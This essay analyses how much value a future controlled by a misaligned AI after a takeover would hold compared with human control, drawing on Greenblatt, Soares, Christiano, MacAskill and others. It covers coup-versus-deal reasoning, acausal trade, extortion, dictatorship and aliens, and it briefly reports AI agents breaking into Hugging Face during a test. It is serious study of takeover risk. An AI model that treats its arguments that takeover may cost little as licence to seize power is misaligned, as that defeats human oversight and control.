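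We can also infer something about the form of an AI's utility from the fact that it has taken over. In an interview with the podcast host Wiblin, MacAskill argues that a risk-averse AI would prefer a guaranteed modest payout to a gamble on taking over the world. Suppose humans could credibly offer an AI a billionth of the reachable resources. Its alternative is a coup that has a 50% chance of getting it everything and otherwise leaves it with one part in 10³⁰. An AI whose utility is linear in resources would value the coup 500 million times as much as the deal. An AI with logarithmic utility would take the deal, because the deal's utility is ln(10⁻⁹), or about −20.7, while the coup's expected utility is about −34.5.

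AIs that attempt a takeover are therefore more likely to value resources linearly, and a linear AI with slight concern for welfare spends nothing on it. Takeover attempts are less skewed toward linear AIs if humans offer no deal or the AI is almost certain to win, since even a cautious AI might then seize power.

### When several AIs share control

When AIs with different goals divide control, a minority goal keeps the resources its owner holds. Suppose 100 AIs with linear utility each end up with 1% of the reachable resources, and 99 want telescopes while one wants happy lives. Happy lives then get 1% of the resources, whereas a single linear AI with a 1% weight on welfare would have given them nothing.

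Trade could increase that share. Suppose the other 99 want iron spheres instead of telescopes, and value a unit of iron 100 times as much as a unit of energy. There are 100 units of each, divided equally. The AI that wants happy lives keeps half a unit of iron to build computers and offers the other half for energy. If the others compete to sell, the price will fall close to the lowest they would accept, and half a unit of iron will buy almost 50 units of energy. Good lives then get about half of all the energy, even though the AI started with 1%. If the sellers agreed to hold out for ten times the price, the AI would get only five more units and end up with about 6%.

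If the other 99 want theorems, everyone needs energy for computing and nobody will give it up for little in return. But if proving theorems takes conscious minds, the AI that wants happy lives could trade energy for making those minds happier. Suppose happier mathematicians are 0.5% less productive. The AI could give the others its 1% of the energy if they promised to use only the happier design. They would then get 99.5 units' worth of theorems instead of 99. If the change raised the mathematicians' welfare density from 0 to 0.05, V would be 0.05R, five times what the AI could have produced by spending its own 1% on the best possible lives.

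All this depends on at least one of the AIs wanting welfare. If all 100 came from similar training, they might have similar goals, and none would want it. The AIs would also need a way to enforce agreements across millions of light years, perhaps by putting a jointly designed system in charge of each galaxy. And AIs that wanted to create misery could trade in the same way to create more of it.

Dividing control could also be bad for the humans alive today. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Expanding a few days sooner makes almost no difference to the total resources AIs get, but it could give one AI a much larger share. Soares expected less fighting because he thought a single AI would probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. In that case, there would be no other AIs nearby to trade with.

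### Trade without contact

An AI that controlled everything within reach might still cooperate with civilizations too far away to ever exchange signals with it. Such cooperation between agents who cannot interact but can predict one another is called acausal trade.

In the simplest case, two copies of a program are in separate sealed rooms, and each can keep $1 or have $3 sent to the other room. Because they run the same code on the same information, they will make the same choice. If a program reasons that it can't affect what its copy chooses, both keep their dollar and each ends up with $1. If it takes into account that its copy will reason as it does, both give and each ends up with $3.

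The two agents don't have to be copies, as long as each can work out what the other would do. Suppose an AI that wants telescopes has 100 stars, ten of which would yield only a tenth of the usual number. Somewhere beyond its reach, a civilization that wants happy lives also has 100 stars, ten of which are similarly bad for happy lives but good for telescopes. If each uses its ten bad stars for the other's goal, the AI loses one star's worth of telescopes at home and gains ten far away. The civilization gains just as much in happy lives. Nothing travels between them, but each does its part because it predicts that the other will do so only if the other predicts the same in return.

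This works only if the AI thinks such civilizations exist and can predict roughly what they would do. It also has to care about telescopes it will never see, and to treat its own choice as connected to the civilizations' choices even though it can't cause them to do anything. Some theories of rational choice reject that last step, because the distant civilization will act the same way regardless, so giving up ten stars only loses telescopes.

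Christiano described why even an AI with no concern for humans might spare them. Humans elsewhere who kept control of their own future could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that had really won couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of those simulations. Sparing humans would take so few of its resources that even a small chance of a reward might be reason enough.

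Christiano also mentioned evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent's cooperation is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are cooperating too. The agent doesn't need to predict what any particular partner will do. He thought this was enough for an AI to care very slightly about whatever matters a lot to evolved civilizations. Soares replied that the idea had seemed like mumbo-jumbo whenever he looked at it closely.

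Greenblatt gives about a 75% chance that trade, including ordinary trade with aliens the AI meets, would make it worth devoting more than one part in 10 billion of the AI's resources to keeping humans alive. That assumes the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for something else. The reader who proposed the 1,000-unit stars was far less optimistic, putting the chance at 1% for trade with humans in other branches of the quantum multiverse (the parallel histories that some physicists think exist) and 5–10% for trade with aliens. That reader thought the aliens would have to be sad about the loss of humans in particular, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for.

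Total welfare would be higher if the buyers accepted a trillion happy beings elsewhere. Buyers who wanted to save humans would trade for a planet or a set of brain scans, while buyers who wanted as much happiness as possible might trade for many galaxies of happy beings. So trade could be very likely to save humans even if V is tiny.

Greenblatt guesses that acausal trade might supply half the value of a future under misaligned AI, which is roughly consistent with his other numbers. He puts the gains from trade at perhaps 10% of the value of our universe, close to the ninth of achievable value that he expects from the AI's own goals. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), Shlegeris and Greenblatt discuss how good the future might be on a scale where zero is an AI maximizing something worthless. Greenblatt adds that this zero already partly includes acausal trade, so it doesn't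 mean a universe without value.

V overstates what such trades achieve. In the ten-star example, the AI's region gains ten stars' worth of happy lives, but the distant civilization gives up ten stars that would have produced one star's worth. V counts all ten, while total welfare across both regions rises by only nine. If the distant civilization gave up stars that were nearly as good for happy lives as the ones it received, total welfare would barely rise.

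### Whether the AI could do more harm elsewhere

An agent that can predict others can threaten them as well as trade with them. It might commit itself to creating misery unless a distant civilization gives up some resources. Greenblatt thinks extortion is unlikely to capture more than 5% of usable resources, partly because carrying out a threat wastes resources. That is less than his 10% for gains from trade, though he calls himself "wildly uncertain" about both.

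Another participant in the thread was more worried. One danger is a commitment race, in which each side rushes to commit to a threat before the other does, without thinking it through properly. Greenblatt suggests a simple defence, which is for an agent to commit now to act later as though it had always followed whatever commitment policy it eventually judges right. He thinks this probably works in practice but doesn't find it obvious.

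The participant also argued that a misaligned AI's influence elsewhere could matter more than what it did with its own galaxies. Our universe may be such a small part of everything that most of the good or harm a civilization from Earth does would come from its acausal influence. For example, there might be vulnerable AIs elsewhere that a distant agent could manipulate or take over just by being predictable to them. A misaligned AI would compete with better civilizations for control of those AIs. If its influence was bad, the harm could outweigh all the value it created at home through trade. Someone who counts all welfare would have to include that harm in addition to V, which covers only the resources within the AI's reach.

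Greenblatt replied that being small reduces both what an AI can do at home and what it can get others to do. Suppose there are a million equally large civilizations. Our AI has a millionth of the total resources, so it can offer the others only a millionth of what they might want, and they have reason to give it only about that much in return. Its influence would then roughly match its own resources. Greenblatt agreed that acausal trade could still account for most of the value or harm, but he thought this would be because civilizations wanted very different things, or cared more about our universe than its owner did.

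His reply works better for trade than for manipulation, because an agent that can take over vulnerable AIs doesn't have to offer them anything. If a thousand manipulators divided a million vulnerable civilizations equally, each would gain a thousand times what it started with. Gains that large can't be common if Greenblatt is right that extortion and similar tactics capture less than 5% of resources overall, since the average civilization could then gain at most about 5% of its own resources. But the 5% figure is a guess, and the participant's objection is largely a reason to doubt it.

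Even if manipulation were common, the harm our AI did would depend on who would otherwise have won. Taking a galaxy from a civilization that would have filled it with happy minds would be a great loss, but little would change if the galaxy would otherwise have gone to another telescope-builder. There could also be more suffering elsewhere than people usually assume. On the podcast with Shlegeris, Greenblatt guesses that about 0.5% of all the resources anyone ever uses, here or in other universes, go to suffering that someone creates on purpose. If the worst use of resources is five times as bad as the best use is good, as he also guesses, that suffering would cancel out the best possible use of 2.5% of those resources.

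## What the AI's share should be compared with

To say how bad an AI takeover would be, we need to estimate what would have happened without it. Let R be the most welfare that the reachable resources could produce, and suppose an AI that took control would produce 0.05R. If humans would have produced 0.5R, the takeover loses 90% of the future's value. If they would have produced only 0.001R, the takeover makes the future fifty times as valuable.

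Let H be the expected welfare under human control and A the expected welfare under an AI that has taken over, and let f = A/H. A takeover then loses H − A, which is (1 − f) × H. Preventing a takeover that has probability p saves

p × (1 − f) × H

### When the ratio matters

If the chance of takeover is 10%, preventing it saves 0.1H if AI control is worthless (f = 0) and 0.07H, only 30% less, if f is 0.3. But if f rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the saving falls tenfold, from 0.01H to 0.001H. Preventing the takeover saves nothing if f is 1, and lowers total welfare if f is above 1.

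So people who think f is small can disagree about its exact value and still agree about how much effort to put into preventing takeovers. Soares expects f to be close to zero and Greenblatt puts it at 0.1 to 0.3, but this difference changes the stakes by less than a third. Barnett's rough ratings imply an f of about 0.5, which still leaves half of H at stake. On the total view, people have little reason to care who wins only if they think AIs would do very nearly as well as humans.

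Differences between small values of f matter far more when the alternative to AI control is extinction. If everyone died and nobody ever used the galaxies, the loss would be H, so extinction is worse than takeover by f × H. Suppose an engineered virus is about to kill everyone, and only a misaligned AI that would then take over can stop it. Leaving aside the people alive now, releasing the AI gains 0.3H if f is 0.3 and a billionth of H if f is a billionth.

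A high f also changes how we should rank the risks of extinction and takeover. If f is 0.3, removing a 1% chance of extinction does as much good as removing a 1.4% chance of takeover. If f is 0.99, it does as much good as preventing a certain takeover.

MacAskill sets f to zero in the opening calculations of *Better Futures*. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding both extinction and takeover, and that the future would then be worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing the 20% risk would gain 0.2 × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as feasible in the other 80% of cases would gain 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. If the whole 20% were takeover risk and f were 0.5, removing it would gain only 1%, and the ratio would be 72.

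### What people would do with galaxies

Barnett expects people to spend mainly on themselves and their families. Greenblatt is much more hopeful and expects that under human control, more than half of intergalactic computing would go to uses people chose after careful and altruistic reflection. He thinks it's fairly natural for people to reflect and become smarter, and he expects their preferences to change far more over the next ten million years than they have over the last two thousand. People who never reflect probably won't want vast amounts of computing anyway.

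Trade could then greatly increase the share of resources used for welfare. Greenblatt supposes that 10% of people, weighted by wealth, want to use the galaxies for something like total welfare, while the other 90% compete for status. The status-seekers might want land on Earth, which would become extremely expensive, or the best-looking stars. They would have little use for dim galaxies full of computers, so the 10% could buy these cheaply and end up with most of the computing.

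The argument fails if many other people also want things that take up galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that selfish wants can keep growing with wealth. Someone might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies just to own them, or want a bigger galactic art installation than a rival's. Suppose 10% of people want to create good lives, another 10% collect galaxies, and 80% want land on Earth. The first two groups would bid against each other for the galaxies the rest were selling, and each might end up with about half the total.

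On the total view, though, how much welfare selfish spending produces depends on what people want. Filling a galaxy with blissful copies of oneself would produce a lot of welfare, even if the motive were vain, whereas merely owning a galaxy would produce none. Barnett could therefore be right that people will spend on themselves but wrong about how much welfare would result.

The closest thing to evidence is how today's very rich use their money, and it's ambiguous. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, that brings in $800 billion a year, of which they give away around $50 billion, or 6%. But billionaires reinvest most of their income, so their giving is perhaps 20–50% of what they actually spend. The 6% figure supports Barnett's view, while the 20–50% figure supports that of Greenblatt, who thinks rich people already devote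 a reasonable fraction of their resources to altruism. Which figure is the better guide depends on what billionaires eventually do with their savings, which most of them haven't decided.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also roughly guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people whose wants grow in proportion to resources as in the whole population. These people would be the serious bidders for the galaxies. If one person in ten is altruistic, as in Greenblatt's example, altruists would face almost no competition. If one in a hundred is, altruists would make up only about a tenth of the serious bidders.

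### Why a future without catastrophe could still be poor

Even if altruists got most of the galaxies, they might not use them well. In *Better Futures*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, and that people probably won't all agree on one of them and aim for it.

A wealthy, free and peaceful civilization could go wrong in ways that nobody living in it would notice. It might ban the most valuable experiences, much as most countries ban recreational drugs. It might use up its energy early because it cares less about later generations. It might let the first people to reach each galaxy keep it. It might fill the galaxies with people who lead rich, striving lives. If hedonism is true, simpler, blissful minds would produce far more welfare from the same matter.

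Past moral progress offers limited reassurance, because much of it came from people who stood up for themselves, such as slaves, women and workers. Chickens can't protest, and factory farms, which didn't exist in 1900, now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year. People who are never created can't protest either, and engineers could design digital workers that never object to anything.

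It doesn't help much either that people today agree about many good things. A hedonist and someone who thinks welfare consists of getting what one wants both favour curing malaria, since healthy people tend to enjoy life more and to get more of what they want. But once they can design minds from scratch, the hedonist will want minds that feel as good as possible, and the other will want minds with desires that are easy to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but perhaps not after a hundred miles.

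Superintelligent advisers could help people reason better, but people would have to want the advice. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their aims, not whether the aims are wrong. Someone might also learn that a million years of thought would lead them to stop favouring their own family, and decide they would rather not change in that way.

Moorhouse and MacAskill still think trade is the most likely way to reach a very good future. Most people might be content with a wonderful civilization in the Milky Way, and a minority of total utilitarians could have every other galaxy. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. But people who can trade can also make threats. If 1% of resources went to carrying out the worst possible threats, the future would lose about 2% of its value for someone who weighs good and bad equally. For someone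 who gives the bad a hundred times as much weight, the future would have negative value overall.

In 2022, MacAskill thought that the future, if humanity survives, would be worth less than 1% of what it could be. Some of the arguments in *Better Futures* moved him close to 10%, and after analysing them in more depth he settled on 5–10%. These are percentages of the value of the best feasible future, which he and Moorhouse define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They also cover everything that may be valuable, not only welfare. H as a fraction of R could therefore be somewhat lower or higher.

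This estimate looks hard to square with Greenblatt's, but both could be right. Suppose half of all the computing goes to careful altruists. A tenth of them have the right idea of which lives are best, and the rest create lives with a hundredth of that welfare density, the kind of gap that Greenblatt thinks could easily arise between two agents who both want good experiences. The total is

0.5 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) × R ≈ 0.055R

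That is within MacAskill's range if the best feasible future is close to R. If nine tenths of the altruists had the right idea instead, the total would be about 0.45R. Greenblatt thinks his own considered values are probably close to those of many other people who reflect, so he would expect a total nearer 0.45R. He and MacAskill disagree mainly about how far thoughtful people would come to agree.

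A low H doesn't have to mean that people lead bad lives. One reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that our own world might be worth only a tiny fraction of the best future even with all its harm and pain removed. A human civilization that achieves only 5% could still be a wonderful place to live.

The future humans would produce could also be worse than nothing. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises the toy model in which the future's value is a product of factors between 0 and 1, because such a product can never be negative and it's easy to imagine futures with negative value. This is a good objection, and it also limits the use of f. If humans would produce −0.01R and an AI −0.02R, then f is 2, which wrongly suggests that the AI did twice as well. The difference H − A correctly gives a loss of 0.01R.

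### Reading off the ratio

The table gives f for three human benchmarks and three AIs.

| What the AI would produce | Humans produce 0.5R | Humans produce 0.05R | Humans produce 0.001R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05R | 0.1 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.001R | 0.002 | 0.02 | 1 |
| A billionth of R | 0.000000002 | 0.00000002 | 0.000001 |

The left column is for readers who expect thoughtful people to agree and to get most of the galaxies. The middle column uses the bottom of MacAskill's range, and the right column describes humans who use almost everything for things that produce little welfare. The last row could describe an AI that devotes about 20 galaxies to the best possible lives and uses the other 20 billion for telescopes.

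In the left column, preventing a takeover saves at least 90% of H whichever AI it is. In the middle column, it saves either at least 98% of H or none of it, depending on the AI. A takeover by an AI that produces 0.05R is a catastrophe by the first benchmark and no loss by the second, even though the AI does the same thing with the galaxies. Much of the dispute between Greenblatt and Barnett could therefore be about what humans would do with the galaxies.

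The lower H is, the more f depends on unlikely but excellent outcomes. A 5% chance that an AI devotes everything to the best possible lives adds 0.05R to A. This raises f by only 0.1 if humans would produce 0.5R, but by 1 if they would produce 0.05R, which is enough by itself to make AI control as valuable as human control.

The table is misleading if we treat its rows and columns as independent, because whatever makes it hard for humans to find the best use of a galaxy may make it hard for AIs too. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe three possibilities for what happens after a great deal of reflection under good conditions:

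- Hardly anyone ends up agreeing with anyone else about what is good.
- Humans mostly come to agree with one another, but AIs and aliens don't join them.
- A fairly large fraction of humans, AIs and aliens all come to agree.

If humans alone agree, H is large and f is close to zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that many people hold this view, but they find it less plausible than either of the others. Even two people who become classical utilitarians have to decide which of an astronomical number of possible experiences is best, and what kind of brain or computer produces it most efficiently. The preferences humans share don't seem precise enough to lead them to the same answer. Something about the world might lead them to agree, for example if having a good experience tends to make any mind believe that the experience is good. But that should lead AIs to agree as well, at least those that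 can have such experiences.

The case against humans agreeing with each other but not with AIs is weaker if the target is wider than Moorhouse and MacAskill think. If thousands of kinds of blissful mind are at least half as good as the best kind, people only have to care about bliss, not agree on one kind of mind. Humans might well share that concern even if AIs don't.

If humans and AIs would all come to agree after reflection, f could be close to one, but only if the AI goes through that reflection and acts on the result. An AI that fixed its goals on the day it took over would do neither. H would also be large if humans and AIs would agree, so a total utilitarian could expect a very good future and still see little to gain by keeping AIs out of power, as long as those AIs were open to changing their minds.

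If nobody agrees with anybody, H and A are both tiny and f could be almost anything, so it is risky to average f over the possibilities. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In the first, only humans agree, H is 0.5R and A is 0.001R, so f is 0.002. In the second, nobody agrees, H is 0.0001R and A is 0.0002R, so f is 2. The average f is about 1, which suggests that a takeover would lose nothing. But the expected value of H is about 0.25R and that of A is about 0.0006R. A takeover would lose nearly all of the expected value of the human future, because almost all of that value comes from the first case.

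### If a few people would take over instead

Preventing an AI takeover doesn't guarantee that humanity as a whole will decide what happens. A small group, or even one person, might use obedient AIs to seize power. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that this would be worse than an AI takeover, though he describes his essay as a rough research note.

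Davidson expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does. Evolution favoured selfishness in our ancestors whenever they could get away with it, and people still benefit from subtler kinds of selfishness in ordinary life. Developers can watch an AI throughout its training and try to reward only good behaviour.

But an AI that takes over may not have the values of an average AI. Davidson first models the values of humans and AIs as two bell curves. AIs have better values on average, but their curve is also wider because we know much less about what they will want. If only agents below some moral threshold seize power, the AIs below it could be worse than the humans below it. He then argues that this model is misleading, because whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects laws and other people's authority, and only partly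 on what it wants for the distant future. A takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI defer to them, but it would be weaker evidence that they had also failed to give it good values.

The people most likely to seize power are a bad sample too. Davidson expects them to be unusually self-obsessed and callous, and he thinks humans are more likely than AIs to hurt others out of sadism or revenge. A ruler who already had everything might behave better, since he would have less to gain from mistreating people. Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence. An AI able to take over the world would probably avoid disastrous mistakes with threats and with trade between distant civilizations. A human might not, though one who listened to AI advisers could do just as well.

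Davidson himself raises the most serious problem for his view. Developers increasingly train AIs on tasks that a program can grade, which may give an AI drives towards tidy code, efficient use of resources and difficult problems. An AI with only those drives would do almost nothing of value with the galaxies. Davidson still expects a mixture, in which kindness from other parts of the training produces a great deal of value while large parts of the future go to waste. His description of existing AIs as nice, patient and honest dates from January 2025, well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* said that several people had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

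On the total view, a ruler's cruelty on Earth matters much less than whether he wants distant galaxies to contain good lives. Suppose 1% of people want that. A ruler chosen at random has a 1% chance of being one of them, while a parliament of 1,000 would probably include about ten. If each member used an equal share of the galaxies, the expected share for good lives would be 1% in both cases. But if the ten could buy unwanted galaxies from the others, as Greenblatt imagines, they might end up with more than half. A single ruler has nobody to buy from, so dictatorship could greatly reduce the expected share for good lives even if the dictator were no worse than average.

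Some people would dispute this. Moorhouse and MacAskill found that a surprising number of readers of their drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and doing it. If those readers are right, concentrated power would matter much less, but a misaligned AI might work out what was best too.

The chance of a human dictatorship lowers the benchmark. If preventing an AI takeover leads to a dictatorship 30% of the time, and a dictatorship is worth a tenth as much as broad human control, the benchmark falls from H to 0.73H. An AI worth 0.2H then has an f of 0.27 instead of 0.2. MacAskill gives a more general reason to lower the benchmark. A world that only just avoids a catastrophe is probably badly coordinated or badly run, so we should expect its future to be worse than that of a world that was never in danger.

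### If nobody from Earth spread into space

Greenblatt considers an AI takeover somewhat worse than a future in which no civilization from Earth spreads into space, because aliens might then settle some of the galaxies. But he considers it much better than a future in which nobody ever uses those galaxies.

Let q be the fraction of our reachable resources that aliens would eventually use if nobody from Earth did, and let a be the value of alien control relative to human control. With no civilization from Earth, our reachable resources would produce a value of q × a × H. The AI does better than that if f is greater than q × a, so any positive f is enough if q is zero.

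Greenblatt's ranges are 0.1–0.3 for f and 0.5–0.9 for a. At their midpoints, as calculated earlier, the AI does better only if aliens would use less than about 29% of the resources. That threshold could be as low as 11% (if f is 0.1 and a is 0.9) or as high as 60% (if f is 0.3 and a is 0.5). He doesn't give a figure for q, but his ranking implies that he puts it somewhat above the threshold.

The possibility of aliens hardly affects the comparison between humans and AIs, since both would take roughly the same galaxies. But it can reverse the comparison between takeover and extinction. Suppose f is 0.2, a is 0.7, and aliens would use half of the resources. The aliens would then produce 0.35H after human extinction, while the AI would produce 0.2H after a takeover. On the total view, letting the virus kill everyone in the earlier example would then be better than releasing the AI.

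But aliens may have trouble with their own AIs. Greenblatt's estimate is for aliens who are themselves in charge. In the mixture that Soares used, aliens keep control 50% of the time and lose it to a misaligned AI 30% of the time, so they keep it in five cases out of eight. If an alien-built AI is worth as much as ours, the average value of a drops from 0.7 to

5/8 × 0.7 + 3/8 × 0.2 ≈ 0.51

The threshold for q then rises from 29% to about 39%. The exact figure means little because it combines guesses from two people who disagree about a great deal, but the correction clearly favours takeover over extinction.

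a could be negative. Soares roughly estimates a 5% chance that aliens would produce a future worse than an empty universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that someone might expect an alien civilization to be more likely than ours to produce a terrible future. If aliens would use half of the resources and a is −0.1, leaving the galaxies to them produces −0.05H. An AI that got there first and built only telescopes would then raise total welfare by 0.05H, even though no minds with welfare would live there.
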